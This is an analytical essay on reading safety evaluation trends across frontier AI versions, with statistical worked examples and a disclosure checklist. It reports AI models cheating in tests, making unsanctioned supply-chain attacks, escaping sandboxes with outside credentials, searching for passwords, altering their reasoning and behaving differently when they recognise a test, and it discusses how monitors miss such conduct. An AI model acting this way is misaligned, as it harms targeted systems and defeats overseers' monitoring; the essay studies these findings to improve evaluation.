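AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, measured a kind of misbehaviour that could plausibly rise or fall with capability. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI counted a model as cheating when it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to the goal, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. AISI used an automated monitor to look for such attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

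All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models.

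The fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 looks like progress within a line, but it could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 475 runs and all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.141 × 0.859 / 475 + 0.114 × 0.886 / 475) = 0.0216, or 2.16 percentage points

The fall of 2.7 points is therefore 2.7 / 2.16 = 1.25 standard errors. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 21% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 1.5. If the runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, they are probably not independent, and the right standard error could be different. The rate then rose by 1.2 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the three versions show no steady trend.

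The gap between the two developers is clearer. On the same assumptions, the OpenAI models cheated in about 12.7% of runs and the Anthropic models in about 8.4%, a difference of 3.4 standard errors. That calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs of these five snapshots, so it does not establish how the developers' future models will compare.

The monitor may also have missed some cheating, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. This could distort trends if some models' cheating is harder to detect. Suppose two models both cheat in 14% of runs, but the monitor detects 95% of one model's cheating and 80% of the other's. Their measured rates would be 13.3% and 11.2%, a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

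### Predicting the next model's safety

Knowing only that the next model will be more capable does little to help predict most of its safety scores. In a straight-line prediction, a correlation of *r* reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − *r*²). Capability's correlation of −0.16 with avoiding harmful acts reduces the error by about 1%, and its correlation of +0.34 with resisting jailbreaks reduces it by about 6%. By the same calculation, also knowing the developer would reduce the remaining error by about 19% for avoiding harmful acts and 34% for resisting jailbreaks. These last two figures are probably too high for new models, because they come from the same models used to estimate the differences between developers.

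A forecaster should therefore start from the score of the same developer's most recent comparable model on the same safety measure, and allow for change in either direction. The case for expecting improvement is strongest for resistance to malicious users. All five version changes in *LPS-Bench* raised it on average, although DeepSeek's gain was tiny. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes safeguards as improving, though protection still varies between companies and the safeguards of every system tested could be bypassed. The evidence supports no general direction for cheating or for harmful acts in fictional scenarios.

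Dangerous knowledge is the main exception, because *Safetywashing* found such a strong link between it and capability. The next model will probably have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, unless its developer removes or suppresses it. Greater capability can also make a given rate of misbehaviour more harmful. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that cause more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

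## Comparing versions, tasks and deployment contexts

Forecasting a new version's score from the previous version's score requires a fair measure of how the two versions differ. Subtracting one published score from the other is a poor measure because the developer may have changed the questions, the grader or the test settings in between. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such changes mean that scores from the company's earlier cards are generally not comparable with the newest ones.

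### Pairing results item by item

A fair comparison of two versions takes four steps:

1. Run the old version again alongside the new one, with the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget.
2. Give both versions the same items and mark all the answers with the same grader. If the old version is no longer available, its saved answers can at least go through the new grader.
3. Match the two results for each item and count the items on which they differ.
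4. Test the difference within each group of tasks before averaging over the groups.

In this invented example, two versions attempt the same 400 requests:

| Task group | Both pass | Only old passes | Only new passes | Both fail | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (300) | 215 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 75% | 85% |
| Ambiguous (100) | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 65% |
| All (400) | 275 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 76% | 80% |

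McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the items on which the versions disagree:

z = (only new passes − only old passes) / √(only new passes + only old passes)

A z value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For all 400 items, z is 15 / √75 = 1.7, so the overall improvement could be due to chance. For routine requests z is +4.2, and for ambiguous ones it is −3.0. The new version is clearly better at routine requests and clearly worse at ambiguous ones, but these changes partly cancel in the average.

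The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The new version gains 10 points on routine requests and loses 15 on ambiguous ones, so it does worse overall when more than 40% of a user's requests are ambiguous.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it removes differences in item difficulty from the comparison. The standard error of the overall change is 2.2 points with pairing. It would be 2.9 points if each version had attempted a different set of 400 items, and each version would then need about 730 items to match the paired precision.

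A changed result on one item is weak evidence of a difference between versions if their answers are partly random. An item that both versions pass half the time will give different results half the time. McNemar's test accounts for this because chance differences favour each version equally often, but a list of items that the old version passed and the new one failed can include some that changed by chance. Running the old version twice and comparing the results shows how many chance differences to expect.

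Evaluators should also choose the task groups before they see the results. With ten groups and no real change, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Dividing the threshold by the number of groups is a simple way to correct for this. The loss on ambiguous requests would still be significant at the 0.5% threshold for ten groups.

### When the name stays the same but the model changes

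The first step works only if the tester knows which snapshot is running, and the tester cannot always tell this from the product name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made the problem widely known. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

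An earlier draft used only primes and reported a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. A model that tends to answer "composite" would score near zero on such a test, but would score well on composite numbers.

The coding test shows that comparing versions can mislead even when the grader stays the same. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the grader tried to run. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% passed. The June version was therefore worse for users who needed code that ran without cleaning, but better for users who could remove the marks first.

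On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that the results of its standard tests had looked good, but that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that served it. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Misrouting 0.8% of requests could lower a benchmark average by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected answer failed. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the problem.

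Developers' own comparisons face the same difficulty. OpenAI notes that its 2026 scores for previously released models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores published at launch. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and an older model therefore depends on which version of the older model was tested. On 22 September, OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The model had not changed, but the original tests had used a wrong setting.

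A customer can reduce the risk by requesting a dated snapshot where the developer offers one, and by regularly running a fixed set of test items. These runs catch only fairly large changes. If 15% of 400 items change result by chance from one week to the next, the weekly difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a drop of less than 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Better models that do worse on part of the new data

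Choosing task groups in advance works only if someone knows which groups matter. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for them. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort images or texts into categories.

Earlier research found that classifiers with higher accuracy on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a new source. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It suggests that a hospital can choose the X-ray model that performs best on scans like its training data and expect it to be among the best on the hospital's own scans.

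Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which of the new examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of a chosen size on which the correlation between familiar accuracy and new accuracy is as low as possible. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a source the model did not train on.)

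On photographs from a new wildlife camera, the correlation was +0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a selected subset of up to 1,000 images. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was +0.86 overall and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
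|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The trend can reverse on 77% of the X-rays and remain strongly positive overall because overall accuracy weights each group of X-rays by its size. If a better model loses 1 point on the 77%, it needs to gain only about 3.3 points on the other 23% to break even. Both trends are between-model effects and differ only in the examples they cover.

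The likely cause is that models learn shortcuts. In the wildlife data, the reversed subset contained partly hidden animals and infrared images. The images left out of it resembled the training data, for example a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. A model that relies on daylight will do well on familiar images and on similar new ones, but badly on the reversed subset.

Errors in the training labels can strengthen the effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit. When some labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to memorise them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The usual positive trend returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

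### Does the search exaggerate the problem?

OODSelect looks for the worst subset it can find, so its results are an upper bound on how strongly the trend reverses in a subset of a given size. With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, the search could also find a reversal that exists only by chance.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer the second concern well. They chose the subsets using one set of models and measured the correlations on another, where a chance pattern should disappear. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so hard examples alone don't explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted when the two sets of models had different architectures, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although its strength changed.

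These checks test new models on the same examples. They show that new models will tend to have the same trouble with the same 55,000 X-rays, but they do not show how a hospital could tell whether a new patient's X-ray belongs to the difficult group. That group is hard to describe in medical terms. One category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected scans and 61% of all scans, too small a difference to identify the group. Automatically generated descriptions of the image subsets were also unreliable.

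A correlation also does not show how large the loss is. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. That range matches the sizes of the reversed subsets, but a correlation of −0.3 explains only 9% of the variance between models, so the best model on familiar data will tend to fall below average on such a subset but will not necessarily come last.

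The reversal did not extend to vision-language models, which the researchers tested without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from +0.62 to +1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both kinds of data may have been equally new or equally familiar to these models. Still, a buyer of a general-purpose model should not assume that a subset found with specialised classifiers will also be a problem for that model.

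The preprint's abstract describes the positive overall correlation as "often" an artefact of combining different examples. In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues change this to "can be", which fits the evidence better. The overall trend is still a reasonable basis for choosing a model when nothing else is known, but it does not replace tests on groups of cases where errors would be serious.

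### Bias that appears only in ambiguous questions

Subsets are easy to describe when they are split by a feature people can recognise. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the 2026 study of whether training against one bias worsens others, split its questions by how much information they gave. It trained three small models, from Mistral, Meta and Qwen, to reduce gender bias, then used McNemar's test to compare each model's answers before and after training.

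The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and another with a female teacher, and the model must pick the good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "not answerable". The clear version adds that the male teacher has more experience and the female teacher has bad reviews.

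Half the questions about each attribute are ambiguous and half are clear, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes on the two halves. If training lowered accuracy by 6 points on ambiguous questions and raised it by 10 points on clear ones, overall accuracy would rise by 2 points. The study found that overall accuracy masked opposing changes like these, most clearly for physical appearance, where accuracy on ambiguous questions fell in all three models (p < 0.001 in each).

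That result is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing nine attributes in two contexts on three models makes 54 tests, of which about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. But chance would rarely produce such small p-values for the same attribute in every model.

It is less certain whether the fall in accuracy reflects greater prejudice. A model loses marks on an ambiguous question whenever it names a person, whether or not its choice follows the stereotype. Gender training could have made the models more willing to guess, which would lower accuracy without making their guesses more prejudiced. Counting how many wrong answers follow the stereotype would distinguish between the two explanations. Either change could matter to an employer who uses such a model to screen applicants, because screening often involves incomplete information.

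### GPT-6 Astra in two settings

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Most published comparisons support this, but a test by AISI suggests the opposite. Lower rates are better in every row below.

| Setting | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
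|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding work, simulated | Severe misalignment flags | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Workplace software, no confirmation policy | Misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace software, with confirmation policy | Misaligned outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Hard cyber tasks with an off-limits target nearby | Substantial attacks on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI's simulated security tests | Completed out-of-scope attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

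The coding comparison follows the paired procedure closely. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce the next turn, and used the same monitor to label both sets of results. A severe flag marks behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. The z value is lowest if no task produced a flag for both models, and even then it is 39 / √107 = 3.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

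Milder flags as a whole fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common.

The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, which may have favoured Astra. Financial Express reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases at moderate lengths, compared with 16.1% for Sol, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour. If the two models misbehaved equally often, these counts would mean that the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra as Sol.

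AISI reported on 28 September that, in its security tests, Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The 29.2% and 6.3% in the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which gives 0% for the older GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block this behaviour and ran the tests in a simulation that could not reach any real system.

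Those rates count only completed attacks, so a less skilled model can look safer, as on AgentHarm. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would produce the same figures. Astra's greater skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that it engaged in more unsanctioned activity of other kinds. The rate of completed attacks matters to potential victims whatever explains the difference.

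### What separates the two settings

The results do not simply divide into coding and security, because OpenAI's own cyber test, in which the off-limits target was part of the surrounding test system, showed a large improvement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that safety training may have fixed particular behaviours without changing the underlying tendency. Part of its evidence is that milder flags were about equally common in both models, which conflicts with OpenAI's published figures. Even so, the improvement in one cyber test and the deterioration in another fit its argument better than they fit a general improvement.

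OpenAI built its cyber test after a security incident involving its models and did not train Astra on that test. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so Astra may have learned to avoid similar misbehaviour but learned less well to avoid attacking outside software.

Instructions also had a large effect. OpenAI reports that AISI's pre-release tests found 60 out-of-scope attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and two in 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. In a different set of runs, described by Financial Express, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to four of 49 (8%). The starting rates are too different to combine the two sets, but both show a large within-model reduction. With only 49 runs, the 95% interval for the 8% rate is roughly 2% to 20%, so explicit limits cannot be relied on to prevent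 such attacks.

In the workplace tests, the gap between the two versions depended on configuration. A confirmation policy tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes was 15.4 points higher than Astra's without the policy. Adding it narrowed the gap to 5 points because it helped Sol much more. OpenAI applies the policy by default, so the smaller gap is the better guide for ordinary users.

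Both models may also have behaved differently because they noticed that they were being tested. In the coding simulation, this could have made Astra look safer than it is. Its reasoning showed awareness of the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, though a model can be aware of a test without writing it down. In AISI's tests, awareness could have made Astra look more dangerous than it is, if it attacked targets because it believed they weren't real.

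An organisation choosing between the two models needs the results from the setting closest to its own. If it considers a severe coding flag and a completed attack equally bad, and the simulated rates hold in practice, switching from Sol to Astra would avoid about 72 flags over 100,000 coding tasks. Astra's additional attacks would cancel that benefit if the organisation also ran about 314 tasks like those in AISI's tests, or roughly one in every 320 tasks overall. AISI chose difficult situations, so ordinary security work would probably produce fewer attacks, but even a rare type of task can determine which version is safer overall.

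The next version did not continue the improvement. Financial Express cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. A trend fitted only to released models would omit that result.

### Changing only the wording of a prompt

If explicit limits can change a model's behaviour so much, smaller changes in wording might matter too. In April 2026, AISI reported that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic models are. In a five-day project later that year, researchers tried to measure such effects more broadly. They rewrote prompts in 26 ways meant to keep their meaning, and gave them to 14 models in tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy.

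Effects seen in one model generally did not carry over to other models or tests. More capable models were not consistently steadier, nor did larger changes of wording consistently have larger effects. The main exception was the sycophancy test, where presenting a request as hypothetical tended to make models more sycophantic. This effect was smaller in more capable models, but a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

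The inconsistency may partly be noise. The project used only seven original prompts, with 20 runs of each original and four of each rewritten version. For a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between an original and its rewrite is √(0.25 / 20 + 0.25 / 4), or 27 percentage points. Two models could respond to a rewrite in the same way and still appear to differ. With 26 rewrites and three tests, about four of the 78 average effects would also look significant by chance.

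In the sycophancy test, rewriting the prompt changed almost all the models' scores by more than rerunning the same prompt did, which was the clearest evidence that wording matters. The changes had no consistent direction, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of wording on an old version and subtract it from a new version's score. Both versions need to answer the same set of wordings, with enough runs of each to tell a change in behaviour from chance.

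## What a safety report should disclose about trends

Outside readers cannot rerun an old version of a model or discover which results an evaluator left out, so they can separate a pooled trend from a within-model one only if the developer publishes enough detail. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, by Anthropic's own account, when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

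### What existing standards ask for

NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, gives the most direct guidance on reporting benchmark results. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version appears to have followed.

According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their test settings, track results over time, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items. If those item-level results identified the model snapshot and its settings, a reader could calculate both the pooled and the within-model trend. But publishing them is optional, and the practices described in the comment do not include comparing the two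 trends. The draft's account of uncertainty covers randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items, which is not enough to support a claim about models in general.

The Princeton researchers want the guidance to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They ask evaluators to publish how much each task's result varies between runs, because an average can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. Those figures would also help a reader judge whether a change between two reasoning budgets is larger than chance variation.

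Guidance from an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still mistake a pooled trend for a within-model effect.

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it should identify the model version they tested and how it relates to the released one, describe the safeguards and prompting methods, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should also report results under alternative test conditions, which can reveal a within-model effect. They need not report that effect alongside a trend across models, and the standard covers only one area of risk.

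The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, has a chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a model report before release. The report describes the model's available versions, their different risks and safeguards, and how the model differs from the company's others. It also includes evaluation results with samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The Office may therefore have enough information to check a claimed trend, but the code does not require developers to report separate slopes. The public receives at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

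California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A summary can satisfy the law without including a snapshot's test settings or any earlier version's results. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published a pooled trend without knowing that it reversed within models could probably rely on that exemption.

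### A disclosure list

None of these documents requires a developer to report the pooled and within-model trends side by side. The list below fills that gap. Items marked "guidance" are already requested in at least one of the documents above, even if only as an option. Items marked "statistics" follow from the calculations in earlier sections.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
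|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot and configuration | A product name can cover several snapshots, and one snapshot can behave differently under different settings | Guidance |
| Earlier versions rerun | Old published scores may come from different tests | Statistics; guidance asks for comparable results |
| Changes to tests or graders | Scores can move when no model has changed | Guidance, in part: documenting settings and tracking results |
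| Rule for including models | Adding or dropping models can bend a trend | Statistics |
| Exclusions and denominators | A rate means little without the cases it counts | Statistics |
| Results by task and context | An average gain can hide a loss on one kind of task | Guidance |
| Per-model slopes beside the pooled slope | The two can have opposite signs | Statistics |
| Uncertainty at the right level | More runs do not make up for too few models or developers | Guidance for runs and items; statistics for models and developers |
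| Differences between the tested and deployed system | Safeguards, tools and prompts can change the result | Guidance |

A single misreported setting can reverse a reader's conclusion. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model did best on a test called Vending-Bench from the maximum to "high". An operator who read the first version would have expected the maximum setting to work best, but the model scored lower there than at "high".

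Even an exact snapshot may not identify which model answers a customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the topic is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If the older version blocked 100 of every 1,000 requests, the newer one would block about 40. Fable would now answer the other 60 itself, which could change the product's average even if both versions of Fable gave identical answers. A report should therefore give the block rate and name the fallback model.

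The choice of denominator can greatly change how rare the same events look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It found no others of similar or worse severity, so the rate became one in 120 million.

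The second rate is about 2,600 times lower because the wider search includes many transcripts from tests with little connection to hacking. Putting the two rates on one chart would falsely suggest an enormous improvement. The most useful denominator would be the number of cyber tests in which a model had internet access. Anthropic tried to isolate these tests in its first search but missed some. A report on these incidents should give the number of transcripts searched, the rule for selecting them and the number of tests with internet access.

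The choice of tasks can mislead in the same way. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers had selected scenarios that produced failures, and they caution that 20 runs per model cannot support a general safety ranking. The 95% interval for that rate is about 75% to nearly 100%, but it accounts only for sampling error in repeat runs of this scenario, not for how the researchers chose it.

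The choice of which models to include affects capability trends too. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 times its earlier rate to about 1.9 times. Both estimates can be correct, but a chart that left out internal models for one release and included them for the next would mix a change in the models' progress with a change in which models were counted. A developer that cannot name its unreleased models can still publish the slope with and without them.

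### Why the previous version is not enough

A developer that compares each release only with the one before can overlook slow deterioration. If a harmful behaviour becomes 10% more common with each of five releases, it ends up 61% more common than at the start, since 1.1⁵ = 1.61. Each increase might be too small to detect or to change a decision.

Mowshowitz raises a similar concern about the system card for Mythos 5.2, which presents its alignment argument as a list of changes to an earlier argument. He likes the format but fears that Anthropic could dismiss each small change and keep the argument after it has stopped being credible. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on a trend across versions. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. Its listed limitations include sudden changes in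 capabilities or behaviour as models grow.

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping one old snapshot as a fixed reference and rerunning it alongside the immediate predecessor. Comparing the new model with both would show whether small losses are adding up.

A history of safe deployments is reasonable evidence about the next one only if the conditions are similar. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI could behave well in tests before release and acquire dangerous goals during use, for example from instructions that other AI agents leave in shared code. If the new model works for longer without supervision or can change more of the company's systems, the safety report should say so next to the trend.

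### Two recent system cards

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) cover several items on the list. They differ most in how they deal with a model's awareness of being tested.

| Item | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and configuration | Two products share one model and differ in safeguards | Scores for older models may come from later versions than those at launch |
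| Comparison with earlier versions | Rates for five Claude models on a sandbox test | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks, with the same monitor |
| Changes to tests | Refitting the capability index can change old models' scores | A warning that most earlier cards' scores are not comparable, and a correction to one test's settings |
| Denominators | More than 1,800 sandbox scenarios | Number of tasks, with flag rates for each model |
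| Effect of test awareness | How often it occurs, with little or no estimate of its effect | Coding results recalculated without tasks where either model showed awareness |

OpenAI's coding comparison gives readers nearly enough information to assess the trend within a model line. Its workplace tests ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, so they show the policy's within-model effect.

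Google's older model card for Gemini 3.1 has no substantive analysis of the risk that humans could lose control of the model, according to Redwood Research. Readers therefore have little basis for judging whether that risk rose or fell from one Gemini version to the next.

Anthropic's sandbox test shows how much one extra disclosure could add. In most of its scenarios, the model could succeed only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, the newest model, in 3.1%. The rate for Opus 5.5 was almost the same, at 3.3%. With about 1,800 scenarios for each model, that 0.2-point difference has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the results do not show which of the two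 is safer.

The fall within the Mythos line is far too large to be sampling error, but Mythos 5.2 may have been better at recognising the test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness appeared to influence Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts from a separate behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed its behaviour.

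A rough calculation can bound the effect. If the audit percentages also applied to the sandbox test, and models never left the sandbox when they recognised the test, the escape rate in unrecognised scenarios would be 21% / 0.65 = 32% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% / 0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the improvement would remain. The two rates would be equal only if Mythos 5.2 had recognised about 90% of the tests.

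This calculation makes awareness an unlikely explanation for the whole fall, but it relies on rates from a different set of tests. Anthropic could get direct evidence by measuring awareness in the sandbox scenarios and reporting the escape rate with and without it. Scenarios that are recognizable as tests may also differ in other ways, so changing the clues while keeping the task the same would give a cleaner within-model comparison.

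### What METR could see and the public could not

An external review of Anthropic's August report shows that missing details can affect more than the precision of a conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked for METR and read an internal version of the report with material that the public version left out.

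Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Readers can't predict the next model's risk from a series of "low" risk ratings alone. They also need to know the reason for those ratings. If the models were safe because their capabilities were limited, safety will weaken as capability grows, even if the company's record so far is spotless. If they were safe because of good safeguards, the next model could be just as safe.

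The withheld examples also led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who saw only the public evidence would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, not just been less certain about it.

Weak monitoring also makes trends in detected misbehaviour, such as AISI's cheating rates, hard to interpret, because a change in what the monitor catches can hide a change in the model or look like one. Developers should publish the monitor's estimated detection rate for each version, preferably measured by planting known examples of misbehaviour.

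Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not independently examine the underlying data. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore not an independent measurement of the risk.

### Rewriting a misleading claim

The nine invented results from three models, with unsafe-action rates at different reasoning budgets, can show what adequate disclosure looks like in practice. A developer might summarise them this way:

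> Longer reasoning makes our models safer. Each extra thousand tokens reduces unsafe actions by 2.2 percentage points.

The second sentence gives the pooled slope correctly, but the first turns it into advice that is wrong for all three models. Suppose the developer ran each model 400 times at each budget. An adequate version would be:

> We ran snapshots A, B and C at three reasoning budgets each, with 400 runs per budget and the same tasks, tools and grader throughout. We switched off our standard safeguards for these tests and excluded no runs. Across all nine results, unsafe actions fell by 2.2 percentage points per extra thousand tokens, but within each snapshot they rose by 2 points. The 95% intervals for these rises are −0.9 to 4.9 for A, −0.4 to 4.4 for B and 0.4 to 3.6 for C, and the interval for their average is 0.6 to 3.4. The snapshots with larger budgets were safer on average,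 but they also differ in training, and we cannot tell from three snapshots why they were safer.

The intervals follow from the fact that, with three evenly spaced budgets, a model's slope is half the difference between its highest-budget and lowest-budget rates. For A, whose rates at those budgets are 24% and 20%, the standard error is

½ × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 400) = 0.0146, or 1.46 percentage points

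Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.9 points either side of the estimate. The intervals treat the runs as independent and apply only to these three snapshots. The intervals for A and B both include a slope of zero, although the average rise across the three models is clearer.

A press release can state the main point in one sentence: "Our models with larger reasoning budgets took fewer unsafe actions, but giving the same model a larger budget tended to increase its unsafe actions." The full results can go in an appendix.

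### Reruns and leaked test items

If rerunning old versions on every item is too expensive, a random sample is often enough for common behaviours. In the earlier example, two versions attempted 400 requests and disagreed on about 19% of them. At that rate of disagreement, about 580 paired items would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change at the 5% significance level.

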